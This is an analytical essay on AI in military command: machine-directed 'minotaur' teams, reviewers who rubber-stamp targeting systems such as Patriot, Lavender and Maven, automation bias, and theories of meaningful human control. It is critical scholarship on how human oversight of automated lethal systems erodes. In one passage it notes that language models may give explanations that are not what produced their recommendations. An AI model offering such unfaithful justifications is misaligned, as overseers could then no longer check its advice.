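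The argument from speed supports minotaurs only in some kinds of work, because human bodies are slow too. Suppose an officer takes one minute to allocate a target and a gun crew takes three minutes to aim and load. Software that allocates the target in one second cuts the total from 240 seconds to 181, or by about a quarter. Automating the crew's work would save more time. A crew has no time to respond to an incoming missile, so that task goes to an autonomous weapon like the Phalanx in automatic mode. When a headquarters plans a day or two ahead, officers have time to make the decisions themselves. The argument is strongest between these extremes, in work such as artillery, where people still load the guns but there are many targets to allocate among them.

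Sparrow expects domains to differ in this way. He thinks that robots will do all the fighting in space and that infantry will be among the last troops they replace. He imagines a submarine on which a mechanic greases the engines and reloads the torpedoes while an onboard computer chooses what to attack.

### When advice becomes an order

Sparrow and Henschke's example of an AI adviser is a mixed-reality headset that the US Army planned for its infantry. An army request for information listed target detection, tactical predictions and a "digital battlefield assistant" among the possible AI features. The assistant would formally only advise, but it could draw on drones and sensors that the soldier cannot see, and a soldier who ignored a correct warning would endanger the whole squad. Sparrow and Henschke expect the advice to acquire the psychological, and perhaps also the normative and institutional,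 force of an order.

These kinds of force can occur separately. A soldier may find advice hard to resist even though no rule requires obedience, or may fail to follow it despite a duty to do so. Airline pilots, for example, have a duty to obey their collision alarms but often do not. So even a formal order from a machine may not be followed.

A war game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025 provides a small example of psychological force. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a team that asked an AI system for an initial plan. The plan looked valid but did not account for resource limits. The team realised this about thirty minutes into play, yet one member still deferred to the system and said, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

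Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that this evidence is anecdotal. The team did find the error, and only one member is on record as deferring. The system also ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is now well out of date. A better model would make fewer such mistakes, but people could then be more likely to accept those that remain. Whether a soldier should defer to a more accurate machine is a separate question.

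### Whether armies will adopt minotaurs

Chess no longer supports the case for "centaurs", teams that combine a human and a machine. In the 2023 debate, Scharre conceded that chess programs had become so good that a human partner "just gets in the way". Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* nevertheless relies on the chess analogy, arguing that people and machines together play better than either could alone.

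But chess does not support the minotaur either. In the 1997 match, one of IBM's team sat opposite Kasparov and moved the pieces as Deep Blue directed, a small but open reversal of the operator and tool roles. The person contributed nothing to the quality of play. Chess suggests that a machine may not need human judgment, but it cannot show that a machine directing soldiers will win a war. Scharre mentions another role that Kasparov has since proposed, the "shepherd", who chooses a program for each job and then leaves it to work.

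No battle has yet tested the claim that minotaurs defeat centaurs. Sparrow and Henschke base the claim on speed and on the success of AI in games. They admit that simulations do not yet represent terrain and military units well enough for a machine to learn generalship from them. They think that if simulations improve, victory may eventually require handing command to machines.

Armies might still refuse to let AI direct soldiers, or wait to do so. Scharre said in 2023 that the US defence department talked about AI far more than it bought it, and estimated that AI made up about 1% of its budget. He also pointed to professional identity as a source of resistance. Navies resisted steam partly because sailors saw their job as climbing masts, not turning wrenches in an engine room. Officers may likewise resist giving up decisions to use force, which Scharre calls the essence of their profession.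 An article from the Australian Army Research Centre also argues that the profession of arms must shape AI and not be shaped by it.

Sparrow found a similar reluctance among enthusiasts for military AI, few of whom said yes when he asked whether they would build their next submarines with no room for people. He still expects militaries to quickly adopt anything that saves soldiers' lives, such as software that assesses threats, and suspects that staff will start relying on AI for routine work regardless of the rules.

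Surveys of soldiers give mixed results. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that American service members generally question the merits of teaming with machines in a war against a major power. Their trust depends on a machine's technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulation. But in *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast with Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko reports that training can lead cadets to trust and support minotaur warfare. He also says that senior officers have learned to support systems they do not trust, because they believe these will keep their forces ahead of an enemy. Distrust alone may therefore not prevent adoption.

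### The neocentaur

Some officers accept much of the diagnosis but still try to keep people in charge. An essay for the Modern War Institute by William Barry and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College proposes a "neocentaur", which pairs people with different kinds of AI at different levels of war. They call the gradual surrender of judgment to a machine "minotaur drift" and cite Lavender as an example. They argue that commanders should avoid this drift at the strategic level and permit it at lower levels "only by deliberate fiat".

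Barry and Wilcox see the greatest danger in the headquarters of divisions and corps, where tired staff must plan creatively and respond to the battle at the same time. An operations officer told them that in a crisis it is often easier "to edit than create". They would let these staffs use deterministic software, which always gives the same answer to the same question, to calculate, for example, the fuel and time a brigade needs to reach an objective. They would keep some planners away from generative AI that drafts whole plans, because it may suppress unusual ideas.

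The advice to authorise a reversal openly or else prevent it is sound. The reliance on deterministic software is less convincing. Such software can repeat the same error every time, and its consistency may make people less inclined to check it. Barry and Wilcox also overstate the limits of AI when they say it cannot cope with unprecedented situations. Scharre had already described chess and Go programs that found opening moves whose value experts did not at first understand, and models have advanced a long way since. He worried that armies would reject such strategies because they looked strange.

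### The moral objections

Sparrow and Henschke think the moral case for minotaurs is strong. Machine-led teams could reduce attacks on friendly troops, and commanders have a duty not to expose soldiers to unnecessary risk. A country fighting for a just cause also has reason to field the most powerful force it can. They then consider what might be wrong with command by machines.

One objection draws on Immanuel Kant's principle that people must never treat one another solely as means. A machine general might sacrifice infantry to clear the way for a more powerful robot. Evidence that machine-led teams win battles and lose fewer soldiers would eventually answer the fear that a machine would waste lives. But it would not satisfy someone who thinks that human lives should not depend on a machine's decision at all.

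Another objection comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree if they can act only as someone more powerful allows. On this view, laws are compatible with freedom when they come from deliberation that considers citizens' interests. A machine's power seems arbitrary by this standard, because machines do not take part in giving and answering reasons.

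Sparrow and Henschke reply to both objections with their comparison to human command, which soldiers consent to and which can be arbitrary too.

The reply works fairly well against the Kantian objection. An officer who orders a rearguard to hold a bridge while the rest of the army escapes uses those soldiers for other people's benefit, and most people accept that as part of war. But the reply depends on consent, which conscripts never gave, and a volunteer who agreed to serve under officers has not obviously agreed to serve under software. An army could tell recruits in advance that software might command them, though Sparrow himself doubts that many people would enlist to be "fodder for the machines".

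The reply to the republican objection makes human command sound more arbitrary than it is. Military law limits what officers may order, and a court martial can try those who exceed these limits. Software cannot stand trial, but an army could let soldiers question the software's orders, and it could require an officer to withdraw any that the officer cannot justify. Language models can also generate reasons for a recommendation and responses to questions about it, although those reasons may not be what produced the recommendation. Accountability for orders probably matters most to this objection, and an army can provide it or fail to provide it whether the commander is a person or software.

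The comparison with human command fails when people need a commander to face them in person. In the podcast with Lushenko and colleagues, Sparrow says that computers feel no regret and cannot explain to a grieving relative why a son has come home in a body bag. He also imagines a soldier at a checkpoint in occupied territory who can say only that a computer sent him there. Henschke thinks that civilians might deeply distrust an invading force led by AI even if the force obeyed all the laws of war. A human commander can visit the family or meet local leaders, but an officer who had only passed on a machine's order would have little to tell them. A further problem is who should bear responsibility for the deaths, which Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to assign to someone higher in the chain of command.

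They admit that their reply does not answer one intuition. Placing people under machines seems to express the idea that machines are more important than people, or at least better, and it would be an insult for a machine to send someone to die. An officer's order does not rank a machine above a soldier, so the comparison with human command cannot remove this objection.

Not every instruction from a machine insults the person who receives it. A collision alarm does not demean a pilot, because it exists to save the people on board. Ukraine's use of ground robots also puts people first. In The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a speaker calls such a robot "a hunk of iron sent to do the job" and says nobody needs to feel for it. The insult would be clearest if software sent a soldier across a minefield to spare a robot. It seems weaker if no robot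 could do the job and people had decided beforehand how much weight the software must give soldiers' lives, but some of it may remain.

Sparrow and Henschke argue that if it is wrong to let machines tell people what to do, it is hard to see how it could be right to let machines kill people. An army that rejected minotaurs on principle because of these objections would therefore have trouble justifying autonomous weapons.

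### Machines that restrain people

Christen and colleagues would also place AI above a person, but to catch the person's mistakes. In their alternative for the drone over the stadium, the software that checks the operator's choice would intervene if it detected signs of an error caused by stress. They hope that human mistakes will be easier to predict than an AI's, as their experiment with moon landings suggested. The operator would make the fatal choice and be accountable for it.

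A second experiment somewhat supports keeping a person in that position. Under time pressure, participants either made a decision with a recommendation from an AI or human expert, or supervised the expert's decision and could veto it. They trusted the expert equally whether they decided or supervised. They rated the AI as more capable than the human expert but less morally responsible.

In Christen and colleagues' own version of the stadium case, the operator looks closely at who is in the park and sends the drone down somewhere else, where more people are likely to die. The software intervenes and recommends the park. The operator can still refuse, and Christen and colleagues say the final choice is a moral decision that clearly belongs to a person. But the software has still recommended killing the kindergarten children, which was the mistake they wanted to avoid. They do say that AI must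 first become at least as good as people at predicting human mistakes, and that its interventions must not add to the operator's stress.

In *Controlling Humans and Machines* (2016), the law professor Bryant Walker Smith made a related proposal for automated systems that limit lethal force started by people. Nuclear launch codes and smart gun locks already do this, and a digital map could stop a weapon from targeting a hospital. An attack would still require an informed human decision, but the machine could veto the attack.

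Smith worries that a general insistence on human control would obstruct such safeguards. People often prefer discretion to safety, as when they buy cars without speed limiters or alcohol locks. Smith quotes Jeffrey Lewis of the Monterey Institute for International Studies, who says the US Air Force generally resisted technical safeguards on nuclear weapons early in the Cold War because they might make the weapons harder to use in a conflict. However, a lock that fails to recognise a threat could leave soldiers unable to defend themselves.

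A machine that can only block attacks does not reverse the roles when a person has chosen a single target. If an officer orders an attack on one building and the machine blocks it, the machine determines the outcome but gives the officer no order to carry out. The officer loses some power, as the American commanders did when their interceptors would not launch, but does not become the machine's tool.

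When a person's order is broad, either the person or the weapon can be said to choose the targets. Smith's example is an advanced cluster munition, which releases smaller bombs that each look for a target and disable themselves if they find none. One could say that the pilot attacks everything in the area and the weapon spares most of it, or that the weapon selects what to attack. The Israeli Harpy, which searches a wide area for enemy radars and dives into them, fits both descriptions.

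The difference depends on the number of objects. If a person authorises an attack on one object, a machine with a veto can produce only two results, attack or no attack. With three objects it can produce eight, because it can forbid or allow each attack separately. With *n* objects it can produce 2ⁿ, which is more than 10³⁰ for 100 vehicles. If the machine forbids attacks on 97 of those vehicles, it has chosen the other three as surely as if it had been asked to pick three targets.

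Software that can only block shots can still turn a soldier into a tool. A rifle might fire only when its software classifies whatever is in front of the barrel as an enemy. If a soldier picks out one person and pulls the trigger, the soldier has chosen the target and the software can only prevent the shot. But if the soldier holds the trigger down and sweeps the barrel along a street, the same software determines who is shot, and the soldier only points the rifle.

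Smith adds that people may come to rely on such restraints. A pilot who expects a weapon to spare civilians may release it over a village that the pilot would otherwise have avoided.

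## How supervisors with a veto lose the decision

In one kind of concealed reversal, a supervisor keeps a veto over a machine, but working conditions make the veto useless. The supervisor may have too little time or too many cases, and may get all information about a case through the machine. The supervisor may have to justify rejecting the machine's output but not approving it. The supervisor may also lose the skill to find errors, because the machine now does the work that provided practice.

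*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes another case, besides collision alarms, in which giving up control to a machine is right. When US Navy pilots launch an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier by catapult, they keep their hands off the stick, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy's flight manual instructs them to "remain out of the loop" but to monitor the launch closely. Kahn objects instead to organisations assuming that putting a person in front of a machine is alone enough to make it safe.

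### The Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is a US Army missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. When its radar picks up an object, the crew or the computer labels it as friendly, unknown or hostile. The label depends on the object's position, speed and electronic emissions, and on whether it answers a coded radio query called IFF (identification friend or foe). *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, which is L3 on Sharkey's scale, the computer ranks the threats but only a soldier can fire. In automatic mode, which is L4, the computer fires at anything that meets set criteria unless a soldier halts it.

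During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry (2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Ten days later, the Patriot system misclassified the second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, as a ballistic missile.

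The crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no evidence they could have used to challenge the computer's classification of it as a missile. Their battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. The lack of an IFF response was consistent with a missile, but also with a friendly jet whose IFF equipment had failed, which is what the inquiry suspected.

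The missing reply to the identification query was also weaker evidence of a threat than it seemed. In a 2005 review of the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. If only 1% of the coalition flights had failed to answer a query, that would be 410 friendly flights, or more than 40 for every missile. A crew with only a minute to decide is unlikely to work this out, and nothing on the screen would have prompted them to.

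The inquiries mostly blamed the organisation. The British inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence, and it criticised the broad criteria by which the Patriot classified an object as an anti-radiation missile. Kahn and colleagues report that the Defense Science Board found a chain of failures, "some human and some machine". The board judged the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software badly suited to the mission. A 2002 Army manual had made automatic engagement the default, on the grounds that soldiers have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile. Researchers at the Army's laboratory later criticised training that consisted of rote drills and gave soldiers little practice in judgment. The Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War probably made crews trust it more.

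In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and required a soldier's approval to attack, but the soldier approved an attack on a wrongly identified track. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the Patriot, concluded that a semi-automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

In those cases the crew and the computer had switched roles, but the switch was hidden. The computer's label determined whether to fire, and a soldier carried out the shot. Officers and engineers higher up had made real decisions earlier, when they chose the criteria, the default mode and the drills. Those choices determined what would happen to a friendly jet that resembled a missile. The evidence lacks a count of the false tracks that Patriot crews dismissed. That count matters because a crew that had rejected twenty false tracks before believing one would look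 much more like an operator than a crew that had believed them all.

### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same work as the Patriot from a ship and has similar modes, but the Navy relies more on people. Several qualified sailors help identify a radar track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly tracked a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one and fired. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the *Stark*, a year earlier.

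On the *Vincennes*, the crew's judgment determined the result, so the roles were not reversed. The passengers would probably have lived if the crew had deferred to the computer. Time was short here too, so hurry does not always lead people to obey a computer. It may push them towards whatever they already expect. Patriot crews had learned to expect the computer to be right, while the sailors on the *Vincennes* expected an attack.

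Accounts of the crew's error differ. In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say that the crew rejected the system's output, and they cite the shootdown as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject automated advice that is better than one's own judgment. In the 2024 paper, Kahn and colleagues say only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. The 2024 account seems safer, because a sailor who misreads a number under fire has not decided that the computer is wrong. Later research for the Navy also pointed to the design of the Aegis display and to confirmation bias, the habit of noticing what fits an existing belief. The ship's recordings preserved the system's data but not how each sailor interpreted the screen.

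People can apply a crude rule as mechanically as a computer does. A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that IFF equipment may malfunction, and told them to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct answer comes. The manual appeared three years after the shootdown, so it cannot explain what the crew did, but a crew that followed this rule would also have fired on the Tornado.

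Supervisors can also lack information when no computer has filtered it. In 1994 two US Air Force F-15 pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawks over northern Iraq for Iraqi Hind helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. According to Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay by a roboticist and former Navy fighter pilot, someone on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller talking to the F-15s from the same aircraft did not know. The essay argues that human control means little under such time pressure and works best beforehand, when people choose the targets, as with a close-in gun.

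### Lavender in Gaza

People who review a list of targets often have more than a minute, but the list may be very long, as it reportedly was with the Israeli system Lavender. *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024) summarises an April 2024 report by the magazines +972 and Local Call, which relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from photographs, phone data and social connections, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point. The officers said the army knew the system was only 90% accurate, yet they spent only seconds on each name (about 20, one told +972), mostly to confirm that it belonged to a man.

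If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 would contain 3,700 errors, though "90% accurate" may not mean exactly that. Checking each person's sex could remove only the women wrongly listed, not a male civil defence worker whose phone habits resembled a militant's. Lavender's training data reportedly included some civil defence workers.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that a commander makes the final decision to attack. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, points out that reporting on Lavender is very limited and difficult to verify, and that nobody outside the military knows exactly what data it uses.

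A later *Washington Post* investigation, which the NZ Herald republished, drew on more than a dozen people familiar with Israel's systems. They said that vetting a recommended target took between three minutes and five hours. At the start of the war, the military began requiring only one piece of human intelligence, instead of two, to confirm a prediction by Lavender. One person said that at certain times it was enough that the target was male. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions.

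Kahn and colleagues (2026) cite this investigation when they write that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. They think the approvals reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders had accepted under their rules of engagement. The investigation supports the second claim better than the first, because it shows commanders loosening the rules but also describes soldiers who checked nothing.

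A rough calculation also suggests that the number of names was not the main cause of hasty checks. Andersin gives a figure of 37,000 recommendations over the first six weeks. About 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock early in the war. If only 30 of them had reviewed Lavender's names for eight hours a day over those six weeks, they would have had about 16 minutes for each name. At 20 seconds a name, they would have finished within a day. Names did not arrive evenly and the soldiers had other work, so the real time available per name was surely different. Still, if the checks lasted 20 seconds, this was probably because someone wanted targets faster or thought longer checks were not worthwhile.

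Commanders can also determine the number of errors by choosing the score at which a person becomes a target. In an invented example, a cut-off of 90 produces 1,000 names, 20 of them wrong, and a cut-off of 70 produces 10,000 names, 1,000 of them wrong. An officer who lowers the cut-off from 90 to 70 adds 980 wrong names at once, and reviewers would have to find nearly all of them, one by one, to undo the effect.

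If the reports are right, the reviewers who checked only a person's sex were tools in a concealed reversal, because the list determined who became a target and their approval completed the decision. Those who spent hours on a target may well have been operators. The commanders' role depends on whether they knew and accepted the error rate. As Meyer puts it, the level of oversight is itself a human decision. The public record does not include the cut-off scores, how many names the reviewers rejected, how many of those rejections were correct, or how many of the 37,000 people the military attacked.

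### The cost of saying no

A reviewer is less likely to reject a target if rejection takes more work than approval. Suppose a reviewer has an eight-hour shift, or 28,800 seconds, to review each day's 400 nominations, 40 of which are wrong. Approving one takes 20 seconds, and rejecting one takes ten minutes because the reviewer has to write down a reason. Rejecting *r* nominations and approving the rest takes 20(400 − *r*) + 600*r* seconds, so the reviewer has time for at most 35 rejections. Even a reviewer who recognises every error has to approve five wrong targets or fall behind. If the list doubles to 800 nominations, 80 of them wrong, the reviewer has time for only 22 rejections and has to approve at least 58 wrong targets to keep up.

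The accounts of Lavender describe approval becoming easier when it required one piece of human intelligence instead of two. This also favored approval over rejection, though the accounts do not describe a rule that reviewers had to justify a rejection. The Patriot is a clearer example because, in automatic mode, the soldier who wants to hold fire is the one who has to act, and who will have to explain the decision if the track turns out to be a missile.

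Disagreeing with the system may also have become harder inside Unit 8200, the Israeli signals intelligence unit that developed these tools. Its junior analysts could once bypass their immediate superiors and warn senior commanders directly. Two former senior military leaders told the *Post* that the emphasis on technology eroded this "culture of warning". They considered this a significant reason the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 surprised Israel. An analyst who had found Hamas's plans to break into Israel could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time.

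The daily reports that senior commanders received did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources, according to the investigation in the NZ Herald. An analyst could click through to the underlying information, but a former senior official was not sure that even the people who wrote the reports knew which source was which. A commander who distrusted the algorithm therefore could not tell which recommendations to question. Commanders and the algorithm could switch roles even if the commanders read every report carefully.

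### Maven and the war against Iran

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main software for finding and managing targets. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes how it works. Maven combines satellite images, radar and other data so that staff can plan a strike in one program, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. It can suggest targets, help rank them and recommend munitions. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it.

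According to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 staff. Some of those staff presumably looked at the intelligence rather than only copying coordinates from one system to another, and any of them might have noticed that something was wrong. Comparing the two groups' output does not show how many of these checks were lost.

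The United States and Israel went to war against Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US forces, said in March that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that people now have extremely little time to review each target and that mistakes will follow.

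The rate of strikes can differ from the rate of decisions, though, because people may vet targets long before a strike. Albergotti's sources say the US military compiles lists of fixed targets over decades, military lawyers scrutinise them, and people check the targets again a day or two before a strike. On this account, AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports instead that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both accounts may be partly true, for example if the software picked that day's targets from a list people had compiled earlier.

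It is therefore unclear whether the roles were reversed. People set the goals of the campaign. If software picked the day's targets and officers approved nearly all of them without properly reviewing them, the roles were reversed in target selection. If officers picked the targets from an old list and Maven only organised the work, people were still the operators. To settle this, investigators would need to know how many of Maven's suggestions the officers rejected, how long they took over each one and how often they were wrong. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk lies more in whether anyone checks the results afterwards than in whether a person or a machine decides.

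Such checks have not been reassuring so far. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. Recorded harm rose after the targeting software was introduced. This does not prove that the software caused the increase, but it counts against the claim that such tools had made strikes safer.

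### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile strike destroyed a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had earlier put the toll at 175 or more. The school stood at a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. O'Connor calls the strike an AI-linked miscalculation and cites media reports that attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. In March, Central Command declined to comment on whether AI played any role, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

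The best-documented cause is an old database. A preliminary US inquiry reportedly blamed outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Just Security. According to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarised by The Decoder, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. US doctrine makes a further check of the underlying intelligence optional, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for one.

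Albergotti's sources, who were former officials and people familiar with the campaign, blame human analysts, not AI. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because comparing satellite images or doing a simple internet search could have revealed the school. This may be right about the original error, but AI could still have contributed to what followed, because fast software can leave reviewers less time to question an old entry. Some of the sources may also want to protect the reputation of systems they worked on.

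The people who reviewed the target at Minab depended on a machine for their information, whatever AI contributed. The database showed a naval facility, and they had little reason to doubt it unless they compared old and new satellite photographs. The pilots who bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 were in a similar position, although no AI was involved. They followed coordinates from the CIA, which had meant to target a Yugoslav warehouse about 500 yards away. The coordinates were wrong, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process did not catch the error.

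On present evidence, Minab does not look like a role reversal, because the reviewers on the day lost the decision to an earlier analyst rather than to a tool. A database entry determined the attack, but it recorded the analyst's judgment that the building was a military facility. That judgment was right when the analyst made it and stayed in force for years after it became wrong. If the Pentagon finds that the reviewers approved the target because Maven had ranked it highly, the case would be a concealed reversal.

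### Skill that fades

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the remaining mechanism in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People do both badly. They cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Taking over from a failing machine requires more skill than usual, and by then they are out of practice. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. She also argued that the most reliable automation may need the most training, because it gives people so few chances to practise.

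The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is a common example. Over the Atlantic, ice caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, something its automation normally prevented, and did not recognise the stall despite the computer's warnings. Kahn and colleagues report two explanations: the crew faced a confusing number of alerts, and years of flying with so much automation may have weakened their skills.

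The main skill in reviewing targets is recognizing weak intelligence. Israeli analysts once produced about 50 new targets in Gaza a year and had to confirm each from at least two independent sources. A military chief of staff later said that the Gospel, an AI system that recommends buildings and other sites as targets, generated 100 a day. A newcomer who has only approved or rejected finished recommendations may lack the sense of where cases go wrong that an analyst gets from spending a week building one.

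Unit 8200 also cut some of its Arabic specialists as it restructured around engineers. Hamas operatives often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the unit's early software could not tell a conversation about bombs from one about fruit. An internal audit found that some of the language tools misunderstood slang. The cuts therefore removed some of the people best able to catch such errors. Their effect is hard to judge because nobody has published a test of how well the reviewers did before and after the cuts.

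Skill can also fade for reasons other than automation. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had become a moribund career field during the two decades the US military focused on counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could hardly find people to fill targeting posts. The American forces that adopted Maven had few experts left to check it, and Maven let them work without those experts.

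A force can slow this loss by making people practise without the software. For instance, a reviewer might build one target file a week from raw intelligence and then compare it with the software's version. The exercise would take time, and forces usually buy the software because they are under pressure to save time.

### More lawful targets

Restoring the reviewers' skill and time would not solve every problem. Suppose a reviewer has enough of both, rejects every unlawful target and approves every lawful one. If the software proposed far more lawful targets than before, the force would still attack far more people and buildings.

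In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) argues that decision-support systems could make a war far more destructive without any violation of the law. He developed the argument with Yuval Shany, a fellow scholar of international law. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them. Armed forces have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and strike everything the law allowed. Decision-support systems remove much of this practical limit. In Shereshevsky's illustration, people might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year, about 180 times as many.

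This loss of restraint happens above the reviewer in the chain of command. When targets were scarce, officers had to ask which were worth attacking. With a long list, they can attack everything on it that passes a legal check, and they may never ask whether an attack is worthwhile, even though nobody decided to drop the question. If the length of the list then sets the scale of the campaign, the software's output has determined something that commanders used to decide, even though they still choose the goals and can stop the war.

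Events in Gaza and Iran are consistent with this argument but do not prove it. The Israeli military turned to the Gospel when it ran low on targets, and the system let it keep bombing at the same pace. In Iran, Admiral Cooper reportedly told the White House by July 2026 that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of their strikes with progress towards victory. But Israeli commanders also chose to accept more civilian deaths for each militant than in earlier wars, which the software did not require them to do. Shereshevsky acknowledges that his argument is theoretical. He leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without such systems, or would attack as much as their staff could manage.

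Shereshevsky and Shany suggest stricter rules on civilian harm. The law could presume that a strike is illegal if a decision-support system helped to select the target and the harm to civilians exceeds a fixed threshold, or it could allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that "high-value" is difficult to define and that an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. The rules would also depend on how a target was found, so an army could evade them by having an analyst confirm the software's suggestion and record it as the analyst's own. A rule that applied to every strike, however the target was found, would be harder to evade.

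## Human control as responsiveness to reasons

A person can sit at the console, hold a veto and sign off every attack without deciding anything, so control must depend on more than their place in the procedure. In the influential *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that people control a system if it responds to their reasons for acting, and if at least one of them understands both the system and their own responsibility for what it does.

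### The origin of "meaningful human control"

The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, in a series of reports and policy papers. It wanted international law to require such control over each attack. According to *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024), the proposal rested on two premises: machines should not apply force without any human control, and some forms of human control, such as merely pressing a "fire" button, are too weak to count.

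Many governments preferred calling for "meaningful human control" to calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. The phrase allowed some autonomous functions, made sense to people without technical training, and didn't require a definition of "autonomy". But governments could support meaningful human control without agreeing on which weapons lacked it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted to give policymakers and engineers a theory from which they could derive rules and designs.

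### Guidance control

Their theory comes from the debate about free will, which is about whether people can control their actions if genes, upbringing and the laws of physics determine what they do. Compatibilists think they can. Two of them, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, argued in 1998 that moral responsibility requires only "guidance control", which depends on how an action actually came about, and not "regulative control", the ability to do something else.

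In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Zappa plays the banjo because he wants to. Jerry Garcia, a demon, also wants him to play and will manipulate his mind if he shows any sign of stopping. Zappa never does, so Garcia never intervenes. Zappa could not have stopped, but he still plays freely because his playing comes from his ordinary way of making decisions. Without Garcia, he would have put the banjo down if Jimi Hendrix had asked him to play the guitar.

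Fischer and Ravizza set two conditions for guidance control. First, the process that leads to the action must be moderately responsive to reasons. Through this process, the person must recognise strong reasons to act differently, and act on them, in a wide enough range of circumstances. An agoraphobic may know that they should help someone in danger in the street but be unable to go outside. Second, the process must be the person's own, which means that they see how their choices affect the world and that others may react morally to them. This excludes people who act because of brainwashing but includes someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, because that person knows the method is random and cannot blame the coin.

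Critics reply that a manipulator could give someone a mind that responds to reasons, and that a mind shaped by deterministic causes may be no freer than a manipulated one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take no side in this debate. They borrow the theory because it does not base responsibility on a power that only human minds have. If it did, people would lose responsibility whenever they delegated a decision to a machine.

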